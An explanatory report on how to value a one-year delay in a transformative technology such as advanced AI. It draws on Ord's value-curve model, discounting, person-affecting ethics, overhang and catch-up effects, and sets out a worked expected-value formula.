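# How to value a one-year delay in a transformative technology

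## What it means to value a one-year delay

Valuing a one-year delay in a transformative technology means estimating how much better or worse history would go if the technology arrived a year later than it otherwise would. A technology is transformative if its arrival would change the course of history about as much as farming or industry did. Recent authors mostly have artificial intelligence in mind. The paper that began the discussion, in 2003, was about the settlement of space, but the method is the same for both.

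A parts shortage or a new law might cause a one-year delay in a technology that would cure most diseases and make nearly everyone richer. People would live another year without it, and some whom it would have saved would die. Engineers would have another year to find faults in it. Governments and firms would have another year to compete for control of it, and a war could break out in the meantime. Some of these effects count for the delay and some against, and they are so different in kind that comparing them requires a common measure.

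### The curve and the area under it

A delay's value is relative to a baseline, which is the course of events if nobody acts to change the arrival date. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws such a course of events as a curve over time, called the trajectory. The height of the curve at any moment is the value flow, which is the value of the world at that moment, measured in value per year. The area under the curve is the total value. If v(t) is the value flow at time t and the future ends at time τ, the total value V is the integral of v(t) from now until τ. A delay produces a second curve, and the value of the delay is the area under that curve minus the area under the baseline curve.

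One's theory of value determines what counts toward the height. For a classical utilitarian, the height is the happiness in the world at that time minus the suffering. Ord also allows richer theories, which might add value for art, knowledge or the natural world, or subtract value for inequality.

Suppose the world today produces 1 unit of value a year, and the technology, if all goes well, raises that to 10 units a year as soon as it arrives. Suppose also that the future ends 10,000 years from now. If the technology arrives today, the trajectory is a rectangle 10 units high and 10,000 years long, with a total value of 100,000 units. These figures are invented and the calculations are this report's own. The real quantities may be far larger. Ord notes that a typical species lasts roughly a million years and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more.

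### When nobody knows how the arrival will go

The rectangle applies only if the outcome is good. The usual way to deal with uncertainty is to calculate the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone on the day it arrives. The expected total is then 90% of 100,000 plus 10% of zero, or 90,000 units. If better engineering cuts the chance to 9%, the expected total rises to 91,000, a gain worth as much as a hundred years at the higher level.

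A disaster of this sort is an existential catastrophe, and the chance of one is an existential risk. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A world stuck permanently in a miserable condition could therefore qualify even if everyone in it were still alive.

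Expected value is itself a contested assumption. Beckstead needs it because any one project will probably make no difference to how the far future goes, so its value comes from a small probability of an enormous effect. He acknowledges that the simplest principles supporting his thesis imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, beats any chance of a finite one. He calls this fanaticism, argues that rejecting it conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and offers no solution. Someone who refuses to let very small probabilities decide anything will therefore value a delay differently, even if they accept every number in the example.

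### Why a later year counts as much as an earlier one

Economists normally give less weight to a benefit the later it comes, a practice called discounting. Most of the philosophical work on delay gives value the same weight whenever it occurs. The two habits conflict less than they seem to, because a single discount rate usually bundles together several reasons for discounting. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, shows the parts of its 3.5% annual rate:

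| Part of the rate | Size | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth effect | 2.0% | Later people will be richer, so an extra pound does less for them |
| Catastrophic risk | 1.0% | Some disaster may prevent the benefit from arriving |
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | Sooner is preferable simply because it is sooner |

The wealth effect applies to money. The height of Ord's curve already measures how well things are going, so this part of the discount rate is unnecessary. British practice makes the same exception for health. According to the UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, health is discounted at only 1.5%, on the argument that the wealth effect is not relevant to it.

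Risk is a good reason to expect less from the distant future, but a fixed discount of 1% a year assumes that nobody's choices affect the risk. A delay may be valuable because it changes the risk. Ord prefers to value each possible history at full weight, then account for risk through the probabilities of those histories. This allows the risk to vary from year to year and to depend on people's choices.

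That leaves pure time preference. Beckstead argues against it with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years from now, suffering the same injury in each case. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse, which is hard to believe. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the general principle that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

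One reply from economists is that people prefer sooner to later and governments should respect their wishes. Beckstead answers that what a government should do, given what people want, is a separate question from what people ought to want. Ord adds that experiments find people roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to somebody else, such as a future generation. Another reply is that, without discounting, people today would have to sacrifice far too much for the future. Beckstead thinks this is a reason to limit how much morality can demand of anyone, not a reason to think later injuries matter less. A more technical worry, which Ord traces to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, is that undiscounted value adds up to infinity over an endless future. Ord avoids this by considering only futures that eventually end.

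Even a small rate of pure time preference makes a large difference. At the Treasury's 0.5%, the example's 100,000 units shrink to about 2,000. One year at the higher level goes from a ten-thousandth of the total to a two-hundredth, so losing that year looks fifty times more serious relative to the whole future (own arithmetic). The Treasury is cautious about pure time preference and also tests very long-term projects with it set to zero. According to UK government guidance, the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible when a decision irreversibly moved significant wealth from future people to present ones.

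### Whose interests count

Valuing a delay also requires deciding whose lives go into the curve. On the impersonal view, everyone who may ever exist counts, including people whose birth depends on how events turn out. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last another billion, and the survivors of the first war might still live to see it rebuilt.

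The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist already or will exist anyway. If a one-year delay means that an eighty-year-old woman dies of heart failure before the technology can cure her, she loses everything it would have given her, and no later population, however large and happy, can make that up to her. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 62 million over a year of delay (own arithmetic). Extinction is terrible on this view too, but the loss is limited to what the people it counts would lose. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. He judged that comparable to world poverty or disease, provided that nobody then alive could expect to live long enough to benefit from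 much more advanced technology.

The person-affecting view counts only people who will exist anyway, which in practice means people now living. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that almost any action with large effects changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so changes who is born. Delaying something as disruptive as industry by a year would do this on a huge scale, and after a few generations hardly anybody would exist both with and without the delay.

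Its appeal is that someone who is never born doesn't miss out on anything. Beckstead objects that the strict form of the view has implausible results. Suppose two possible futures share no people, and everyone flourishes in the first while lives in the second are barely worth living. On the strict view, neither future is better. A moderate version gives additional people a fraction of full weight. Beckstead argues that unless this fraction is very small, the far future still matters much more than the near future, because there may be so much of it.

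### Four questions behind one number

The idea developed over about two decades. Bostrom's 2003 paper estimated how many potential lives are lost for each year humanity delays settling space, but argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing should still put safety before speed, because never settling space would be much worse than settling it late. In 2013, Beckstead distinguished moving faster along the existing path from changing the path, and argued that a lasting change in values or institutions could matter greatly even without a catastrophe. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, cites both works as precedents for its claim that effects on the long-run future often matter most. In a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Ord represented humanity's future as a curve of value over time, with a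 delay moving the whole curve to the right. In 2026, Bostrom modelled when to launch superintelligence, this time from the standpoint of people alive today.

Between them these works raise four questions, and every valuation of a delay answers them, if only by assuming an answer:

1. What is the added year worth, as a year of life under the old conditions?
2. How much value does the world lose because the later period starts a year late?
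3. How do the risks change, both while people wait and when the technology arrives?
4. Does the same future follow a year behind schedule, or a different one?

In a comment on Ord's model, under *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill gave a reason to separate the question about risk from the question about which future follows, though both concern the long run. The value of the future is its average value flow multiplied by its duration, and on some plausible views, one factor matters much more than the other. For instance, if the future would have zero or negative value on average, improving it would do good but making it last longer would not.

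Many disagreements about delay are between people answering different questions from this list. Someone who points to two centuries of rising living standards and wants further gains sooner is thinking of the benefits lost by starting late. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, accepts that historical record but objects that it contains no evidence on whether faster progress also brings forward the end of humanity. Both sides can be right about the evidence they cite. Someone else might favour delay without expecting a catastrophe, because it could keep humanity's options open. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists slowing an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in AI ability that feeds on itself, among the ways to do this.

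Bostrom's two papers reach different conclusions mostly because they differ in whose interests they count. In the 2003 paper, he argued that utilitarians should maximise safety, but that a person-affecting utilitarian should put more emphasis on speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he found that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He wrote in a note above the online version that he had planned an impersonal analysis as well but set it aside for length, and that the best date, all things considered, depends on factors the paper leaves out.

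Not every dispute can be resolved this way. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, partly out of concern for his own survival. He was 58 when he wrote it and doubted he would reach 65 before an AI catastrophe killed him. That is clearly a person-affecting concern. He and Bostrom can agree that the lives of living people matter and still disagree about how dangerous an early arrival would be.

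### What the area leaves out

According to Ord, the area under a curve measures total value only if value is at least roughly quantitative, so that adding it up makes sense, and each piece of value belongs to a particular time. Many theories meet these conditions, including some person-affecting theories and one that adds up the average wellbeing at each moment. A theory that ranks histories by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not, because the value added by one more happy life depends on how people fared centuries earlier.

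A drawback of the second condition is that the area doesn't depend on whether history improves or declines. Some philosophers hold that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of good, and one could think the same about history. Beckstead, who relies on a similar assumption for long periods of history, defends it with an example. World leaders decide to build a system to deflect asteroids, for the sake of future generations. They then learn that a vast and happy civilisation, now out of reach, lived long ago and planted life on Earth. On a theory that gives extra lives less value the more there have already been, the system might now matter much less. Beckstead finds it unreasonable that the good fortune of an ancient civilisation should affect whether to stop an asteroid. His argument has more force against theories of that kind than against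 a preference for histories that improve, and he accepts that where such a concern matters to a comparison, one should note the limitation and adjust for it.

The area leaves out rights and rules. Ord says this of personal freedoms and unbreakable rules, and Beckstead sets aside questions of justice and of how much one generation must give up for the next. For example, a shortage of parts might delay the technology by a year, or a government might cause the same delay by jailing the engineers. If everything else somehow turned out equal, both delays would give the same area.

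## Choosing the comparison: what is delayed and what is not

"The technology arrives a year later" describes many possible worlds, so anyone valuing the delay has to specify what caused it, what else comes late and what carries on as before. A parts shortage and the jailing of engineers could each delay the technology by exactly a year but would have different effects, because engineers can run tests while they wait for parts but not while they are in prison.

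### What waits and what carries on

Related inventions depend on technical progress, and so does much of the know-how about the technology itself, because engineers learn how a machine fails mostly by working with similar machines. Ageing, elections, the fighting in a war already under way, and the warming from carbon dioxide already in the air follow the calendar instead. If the technology comes a year late, everyone is a year older when it arrives, and a different government may be in office.

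Many processes depend partly on the passage of time and partly on technical progress. The planet would keep warming during a delay, and it would warm more if the delay also held back better batteries. Lawyers can draft safety rules at any time, but tests on a nearly finished system have to wait until one exists.

In the simplest case, Ord shifts the whole curve to the right. He says this corresponds roughly to delaying every kind of progress, social and moral as well as technical, by the same amount. A pure delay shifts the later trajectory in this way and changes nothing else about it. This leaves a gap between today and the start of the delayed curve, which Ord fills with a flat line at today's level. In the running example, this adds a year at 1 unit. Few real events could delay everything so evenly. Ord guesses that advancing all progress by a year might take something like a year's work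 from everyone alive, so delaying everything by a year would mean losing about that much work.

### Delaying everything, one technology or one developer

Suppose the leading developer will finish the technology in January 2030 and its nearest rival in July. In October, another company will start selling a cheap kit for making viruses, which the technology could help people defend themselves against. The country holds an election in November. Here is what happens to these invented dates under three kinds of delay:

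| | Technology arrives | Virus kit goes on sale | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | January 2030 | October 2030 | November 2030 |
| All technical progress slips a year | January 2031 | October 2031 | November 2030 |
| Only this technology slips a year | January 2031 | October 2030 | November 2030 |
| Only the leading developer stops for a year | July 2030 | October 2030 | November 2030 |

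If all technical progress is delayed, the technology still arrives nine months before the kit, but the election now comes before both. If only this technology is delayed, the kit is on sale for three months before the technology can help anyone counter it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 course project, argues more generally that delaying advanced AI alone could leave humanity to face other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, without its help. Slowing all the dangerous technologies together would avoid this, but the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

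If only the leading developer stops, the world waits six months, because the rival finishes in July. The world's delay is the shorter of the halt and the lead. Bostrom calls such a pause burning a lead and notes that it ends when a competitor catches up. Writing in 2026, he thought it unclear who was ahead in AI and put any lead at a few months. If one AI firm paused for a year, it might therefore delay the technology by only a few months and let a different firm build it first, which is one reason rivals are reluctant to wait.

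The added year should also be somewhat better than Ord's flat line when one technology is delayed but the rest of the economy is not. Reed summarises a podcast guest's argument that society could spend years learning to use existing AI models better even if developers stopped training new ones.

Bostrom's 2026 model delays only superintelligence, while people go on dying at the usual rate, whereas Ord's shifted curve delays everything. A result from one therefore needs adjusting before it applies to the other.

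### Learning that it is late and making it late

Someone who wakes up in 2031 to find that the technology hasn't arrived also learns something about the conditions that held it up. Perhaps there was a recession and investors ran out of money. Perhaps the science was harder than expected, in which case making the technology safe may be harder too. A government that decides to delay the technology learns nothing like this from the delay, because its decision doesn't make the science any harder.

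Anyone who simply compares worlds where the technology is late with worlds where it is on time may blame the delay for recessions that it didn't cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession, and the technology has an 80% chance of being a year late if there is a recession and a 20% chance if there isn't. Half of the late worlds then contain a recession, compared with about 6% of the on-time worlds. If a recession lowers the value of the added year from 1 unit to 0.8, that year is worth 0.9 units on average in the late worlds. But if a government causes the delay in a way that doesn't affect the economy, the chance of a recession stays at 20% and the expected value of the year is 0.96 units (own arithmetic).

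The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of the right comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "if A were true, C would be true" holds on his account when C is true in all the worlds most similar to the actual one among those where A is true. To ask what would happen if a glass fell, we picture a world much like ours except that the glass falls, and we don't add a wizard who makes it unbreakable. The most similar world with a late arrival likewise has our economy and our science, up to the point where something holds the technology back. Lewis's account is meant to exclude, in ordinary cases, what philosophers call backtracking, such as reasoning from the late arrival to an earlier recession that must have caused it.

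The computer scientist Judea Pearl drew a similar distinction using causal diagrams. Arrows run into the arrival date from whatever affects it, such as the economy and the difficulty of the science, and other arrows run from the date to its consequences. Conditioning on a late arrival means leaving the diagram intact and looking only at the cases where the date happens to be late. Intervening means removing the arrows into the date, setting it to late, and following the arrows out to the consequences. Pearl writes the resulting probabilities as P(outcome | late) for conditioning and P(outcome | do(late)) for intervening, and a decision about whether to delay requires the latter.

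Changing a choice while leaving the past alone raises a philosophical problem. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, points out that if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories must deny one of two claims that both seem true: that a different choice would have broken no law of nature, or that it would have left the initial conditions of the universe unchanged. Despite this problem, the working rule is still to hold fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on the choice.

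### Why the cause matters

The closest world in which the technology arrives late may not be the one a particular policy would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who says that if they were an Olympic athlete, they would have won the race, but that if they were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, they wouldn't have. On Lewis's account, both statements can be true because the broken leg takes us to a more distant world. Other philosophers think the context has shifted between the two statements. Either way, "if the technology came a year later, engineers would use the time for testing" can be reasonable even though the same claim about a year's delay caused by a war is false.

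Bostrom's models treat the arrival date as something people can set directly, but he warns that they can't. A government ban requires inspectors and creates new authority, while a firm's voluntary pause does neither. If the ban exempts national security, development may move into the military, where there is less openness and more interest in destructive uses. A treaty covering every new frontier system, with effective inspections, might prevent that. But because it would not permit development anywhere, it would also be more likely to become permanent, and some signatories might cheat in secret.

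A recession could cause the same one-year delay without anybody intending it. Firms would have less to spend on both safety and development, and the people waiting for the technology would be poorer. Bostrom mentions recession as a possible result of a pause, and worries that people would come to see the world as a fight over fixed resources. In a supply shock, such as a fire at a chip factory, researchers would keep having ideas but couldn't yet test them at full scale. Limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs might also slow AI, though governments would usually adopt them for other reasons.

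One can value the delay alone first, then add the other effects of whatever caused it. This order is useful because the value of the delay applies to many policies, while the other effects are specific to one. A treaty's other effects, for example, might outweigh the harm or benefit of the delay it brings.

### Catch-up

A one-year halt may delay the technology's arrival by less than a year, because developers could work faster afterwards and recover some of the lost time. If they recover a fraction k of it, the halt delays arrival by 1 − k years. With k at 0.4, the world in the running example spends an extra 0.6 years at 1 unit before rising to 10. A full year's delay would require a halt of about 20 months, assuming the same fraction applies to longer halts (own arithmetic).

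*Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from the research group AI Impacts, describes two extremes. In one simple model, progress follows an underlying curve and developers jump back to it as soon as they can, so k is 1. In the other, they resume at the old speed from where they stopped, so k is 0. The essay places the truth somewhere in between but doesn't say where. A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* also suggests that progress may return to its earlier trend gradually and only in part.

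The fraction k also depends on when the halt comes. Suppose a one-year halt begins with two years of work remaining, and developers afterwards work at 1.25 times their normal speed. This work then takes 1.6 years, so the technology arrives 2.6 years after the halt began instead of 2. Developers have made up 0.4 years of the halt, so k is 0.4. If the system is already finished and the halt only delays its release, there is no work left to speed up and k is zero (own arithmetic).

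A one-year halt could delay the technology by more than a year, because investors may put their money elsewhere, students may choose other careers, and a team that has broken up takes time to rebuild.

### Overhang

Many critics of pausing AI accept that a pause would provide more time but fear that progress would be faster afterwards. Computer chips would keep improving while developers could not use them to train larger models. This stored-up capacity, called overhang, would let developers train far more powerful systems almost as soon as the pause ended. Researchers would then have less time to study each level of ability before the next one arrived, and society would have less time to adapt. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that cheap, powerful hardware would let more organisations build such systems, including some too poor to employ a safety team.

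According to AI Impacts, a limit on the computing power used for training leads to a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if they can then recover most of the lost ground. Raising the limit gradually avoids a sudden end. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, don't build up an overhang.

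AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such bursts in several hundred graphs of technical progress. An example counted only if the pause came from outside the technology and better inputs drove fast growth afterwards. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and no big gains came until 1963, when cars began to use jet engines developed for aircraft. Records then rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Optical cables fit the expected shape better, but their pause came from a technical difficulty, because the next generation needed three changes to work at once.

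Bans gave little support to the idea either. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that the price of alcohol fell suddenly when the ban ended, though the search found no good price data. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would return construction costs to 1960s levels, but they don't expect costs to fall as far as they would have if the downward trend of the early 1960s had continued. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant said the United States navy between the world wars might somewhat fit the pattern, but the navies of the other great powers did not.

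It is unclear how far this history applies to AI. A reader of the AI Impacts study objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The study already argues that a halt would slow progress in chips too, because AI developers are among the main buyers of the relevant chips. Land speed records were different, because very fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

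*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, extends this reply to the other things AI progress needs. A pause would reduce investment in chip factories, research and the tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so money alone couldn't complete it overnight. AI Impacts also expects a very large training run to go better if the developer gained experience from one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

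In response, one reader calculated the effect of a three-year pause. Three generations of chips, each giving four times as much computing power for the money, would multiply the computing power developers could buy by 64. Better algorithms might contribute another factor of 64, and doubling spending every year would contribute a factor of 8. The first training run after the pause could then be effectively about 32,000 times larger. The essay's defence was that chip makers wouldn't invest at that rate if their largest customers stopped buying. Critics answered that people also buy chips for video games and for running existing AI models. One critic thought a ban on only the largest training runs, the sort of pause he considered achievable, would leave about 90% of the problem in place.

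These estimates differ partly because the two sides imagine different pauses. A ban on the largest training runs lets chip making and most research continue, so a lot of new chips and research accumulate for use when the ban ends. A broader halt that drives away customers and investors leaves much less to use later, but it does more damage to the rest of the economy.

Overhang and catch-up also describe the same process. In the example with two years of work left, catch-up shortened the delay by taking 0.4 of a year out of the final stretch, when engineers can study systems most like the finished one. The halt added twelve months with today's systems and removed about five months with nearly finished ones. This trade improves safety unless a month near the end is worth more than 2.5 times as much for safety as a month now. If developers worked at twice their normal speed after the halt, the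 technology would arrive on its original date, but the final stretch would be a full year shorter than in the baseline (own arithmetic).

### Delay and prevention

Stopping one inventor usually doesn't stop an invention. Ord calls an event overdetermined if it would have happened anyway by some other route, and points out that whoever brings it about has only changed its date. His example is farming, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. But the phonetic alphabet arose only once, so an accident might have prevented it or delayed it for a very long time. Scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it had not begun as it did.

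The value of an action depends on what would have happened without it. In the running example, a future in which the technology never arrives contains 10,000 units, and one in which it arrives today and goes well contains 100,000. If a rival would have built it six months later, a firm that builds it today can't claim credit for the whole difference of 90,000. It can claim only the value of those six months, plus any difference made by which firm is in charge. The same reasoning applies to a government that blocks the firm.

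A halt meant to last a year may also last much longer. AI Impacts argues that governments find it easier to pass restrictions than to repeal them, and that the coalition behind a temporary ban is usually still there when the ban expires. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary stop to experiments that combine DNA from different sources. The stop ended after a conference the following year, but strict guidelines replaced it, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the stop. Bostrom describes how a halt could continue without anyone changing their mind, because the people in charge decide "not today" each time the launch date arrives. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a year's halt became permanent would mean an expected loss of 90 units in the running example, equal to nine years at the higher level (own arithmetic).

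## Separating the added year from the later start

A one-year delay adds a year under the old conditions and makes everything after it start a year later. Valuing these effects separately shows that, when nothing else changes, the later start reduces total value only if the future has a fixed end date. People tend to combine the two because at first they look like a single loss, with the world getting 1 unit of value this year instead of the 10 it could have had.

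### Three pieces of the curve

Ord works out the value of an advancement, the opposite of a delay. All progress jumps ahead by a year, so the trajectory moves one year to the left. He divides the curve into three pieces: A is the coming year, B is everything from then until the baseline ends, and C is the year that would have come next if the future hadn't ended. The baseline contains A and B. The advanced world begins at next year's level, so it skips A and goes through B a year early.

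The value of advancing progress by a year depends on whether the end date moves too. If the future ends on the same calendar date however fast progress goes, the advanced world has an extra year, C, after B. It is then better than the baseline by C minus A, or roughly one year at the final value flow minus one year at today's. If the end also comes a year earlier, the advanced world contains only B and is worse than the baseline by a year at today's flow.

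Ord values a delay by making the length of the shift negative. After the flat added year, the baseline's future follows a year late. If the end date is fixed, the last year of that future is lost, but if the end date also moves a year later, none of it is lost.

| | Delayed world gains | Delayed world loses | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | A year at today's flow | A year at the final flow | −(final flow − today's flow) × 1 year |
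| Moving end date | A year at today's flow | Nothing | +today's flow × 1 year |

Ord's approximate formulas for an advancement are accurate to within 5% for shifts of up to a year, provided the value flow changes by less than 5% a year. A transformative technology might multiply the flow overnight, and the approximation would fail for an advancement that skipped over such a jump. A delay avoids this problem because the value flow is defined as constant during the added year, so only the final year needs estimating.

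The earlier example, with 10 units a year for 10,000 years, confirms the result. After a year's delay, the world has one year at 1 unit and 9,999 years at 10, for a total of 99,991, which is 9 less than the baseline of 100,000. If the end also moves back a year, the total is 100,001 (own arithmetic).

The loss of 9 can be counted at the start or the end of the timeline. If we compare calendar years, the delayed world has 1 unit this year instead of 10 and matches the baseline afterward. If we compare pieces of the curve, the delayed world gains a year worth 1 and loses a final year worth 10. Both methods are correct, but subtracting both this year's missing benefits and the lost final year would count the same loss twice.

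### Why the length of the future drops out

Neither formula contains the length of the future. The long middle piece appears in both histories and has the same value even if it starts a year later, so it cancels out whether it lasts a thousand years or a billion.

The delayed world stays a year behind for good, but this only matters while the curve is rising. On any given date, the delayed world is short by one year's growth, which is zero once the curve levels off. Adding up these shortfalls over the whole future gives the total rise from today's flow to the final flow, which is what the fixed-end formula contains.

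The length of the future can still matter indirectly if the flow keeps rising, because a longer future then ends at a higher level. Ord suggests that the resources of a civilisation spreading through space might grow with the cube of time, as the volume of an expanding sphere does. A year's delay would lose far more if growth were exponential. If the flow rose by 2% a year until the end, the delay would lower the flow at every later moment by about 2%, and so lose about 2% of the future's total value (own arithmetic). Ord doubts that value itself could grow exponentially for so long.

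The formula also depends heavily on the final year. If civilisation declines before it ends, so that its final flow is lower than today's, a pure delay does good even with a fixed end date, because the world loses a poor last year and gains another year like the present. If the world instead makes up the lost year, the final flow no longer matters. The loss is then the flow at the moment of catching up minus today's flow, so it is largest if the world catches up at its peak. Ord places Bostrom's argument about settling space here, since an earlier start could bring forward the whole period of growth without changing when the stars burn out.

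A permanent slowdown stretches the curve instead of shifting it. If everything takes 1% longer from now on and the end date is fixed, the loss is about 1% of the future's length multiplied by the gap between the final flow and the average flow. This loss grows with the future's length, though the gap is small if most of the future is a plateau. If the end date moves with the slowdown, the future becomes 1% longer and its value rises by 1%, as long as that value is positive.

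### The gap in the usual case for faster progress

Progress has made lives better so far, so more progress sooner should be good. Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, reports hearing versions of this argument from academics, philanthropists and engineers. On Ord's graph, getting progress sooner moves a rising curve to the left, making it higher at nearly every date.

In an essay on progress published by Forethought, Ord objects that the argument leaves out the end of the curve. Economists often model progress as continuing forever, so however far they shift the curve to the left, there is always more of it on the right. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, because people in each year receive the benefits that would have come a year later, and somebody has to go without only if the future ends. If faster progress also brings the end date forward, it is like skipping a good early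 track on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

Ord lists the Sun burning out, a supervolcano and an asteroid as ends that would come on a fixed date. His examples of ends that progress could bring forward include nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. He doesn't try to say which kind is more likely, and he doesn't conclude that progress is bad.

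Anyone who gives less weight to later value can still prefer to reach the good years sooner, even if that means having fewer of them. Ord finds this troubling because the case for progress would then rest on society's impatience and its neglect of the people alive when the end comes. He also notes that his objection doesn't affect the argument that progress is better than stagnation. That argument applies to a halt that might become permanent, but it doesn't show that a one-year delay is harmful.

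Given this objection, whether delay helps or harms depends on how history ends, which hardly anyone claims to know. But the stakes differ greatly between the two cases, and in his essay, Ord calls for models that account for this. Let q be the probability that the end date is fixed. The expected effect of a pure delay is today's flow minus q times the final flow. If the final flow is 10 times today's, delay does harm when q is above 10%, and if it is 100 times today's, when q is above 1% (own arithmetic). The same formula applies when the end date moves by only part of the delay. For example, if a year's delay postpones the end by three months, q is 0.75.

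Someone who expects a far better future can therefore count a pure delay as a loss even if they are very unsure how that future ends. Ord's objection is strongest against people who expect only modest improvement.

All of this assumes that a year of the present world is worth having. A person who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs the good in human lives would give the added year a negative value and want to skip it, even if the end then came a year sooner.

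### Skipped risk and plateaus

Ord suggests that faster progress might still be good when it brings the end forward, because it might avoid the danger of the year it skips. If the chance of catastrophe this year is 1 in 1,000, a world that jumps straight to next year never faces that chance, though it meets all the later dangers earlier. By the same reasoning, a delay would add a year of danger.

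Whether this works depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from particular inventions, each of which might prove fatal when somebody first builds it, an extra year beforehand adds no danger, because the world still faces each invention once. If it comes from spending time in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals and no good defence against them, each extra year is another chance for things to go wrong. Natural disasters also work this way, but in the Forethought essay Ord points out that they pose little risk of extinction, while progress seems to be creating larger risks.

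Christiano makes a different argument, based on limits to growth. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10^140 times as valuable as modern society. Progress must therefore level off long before history ends, and people in the distant future will live at that level whether their ancestors reached it early or late. He says that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but after that the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

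Christiano also responds to the claim that a richer world copes better with its problems. He argues that humanity itself creates nearly all the problems that could permanently damage its prospects, so faster progress speeds up the problems and the remedies about equally. He concludes that the mix of progress matters much more than its overall pace.

A pure delay still loses value even if progress eventually plateaus. If the end date is fixed, a world that skips a century of poverty gets an extra century on the plateau, which could be worth a great deal. But a century is a tiny share of a billion years, and anything that changes the height of the plateau, or the chance of reaching it, affects the whole billion. Christiano's argument is therefore a reason to care more about safety than about speed, but it doesn't show that speed has no value.

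### The full account in five terms

Most real delays also change the risks, and perhaps the kind of future that follows. Suppose that in the baseline the technology arrives now. With probability p, the arrival goes well and leads to a future worth W. Otherwise it causes an existential catastrophe, which we value at zero. The expected value of the baseline is p·W.

In the delayed world, people first live through the added year, which is worth u. There is a probability h that some other catastrophe ends everything before the technology arrives. If the world survives, the chance of a good arrival is p + Δp, because engineers or rival governments have had another year to change the odds. A good arrival then leads to a future worth W − c + ΔW. Here c is the value of the final year that the later start cuts off, and ΔW covers any change in what the future is like. The expected value of the delayed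 world is

u + (1 − h)(p + Δp)(W − c + ΔW)

Multiplying this out, subtracting p·W and dropping the products of two small changes gives

**ΔV ≈ u − p·c − h·p·W + Δp·W + p·ΔW**

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| u | The added year under the old conditions |
| −p·c | The final year lost to the later start, counted only if the arrival goes well |
| −h·p·W | An extra year of background risk |
| Δp·W | A better or worse chance of a good arrival |
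| p·ΔW | A better or worse future after a good arrival |

The dropped products matter only when a year changes several things a lot. If the year raised the chance of a good arrival by ten percentage points and made the resulting future a tenth better, the two benefits would reinforce each other, and the formula would leave out about 5% of the total gain (own arithmetic).

Counting a bad arrival as zero is also a simplification. A lasting tyranny full of misery would have negative value, so avoiding it would be worth more than W, and the fourth term would be larger.

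### The running example

From here on, the example uses larger numbers, because a tenfold improvement over 10,000 years is modest by the standards of this literature. The world today still produces 1 unit a year, so u is 1. After a good arrival, it produces 100 units a year, and the future ends on a fixed date a million years from now. W is therefore about 100 million (10^8). The chance of a good arrival, p, is 0.8.

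For a pure delay, h, Δp and ΔW are all zero. The added year brings 1 unit. The lost final year would have been worth 100 but had only an 80% chance of existing, so the expected loss is 80. The change in value is 1 − 80 = −79. If the end date moves with the arrival, c is zero and the change is +1. If the end date is fixed but a billion years away, W grows a thousandfold and the change is still −79 (own arithmetic).

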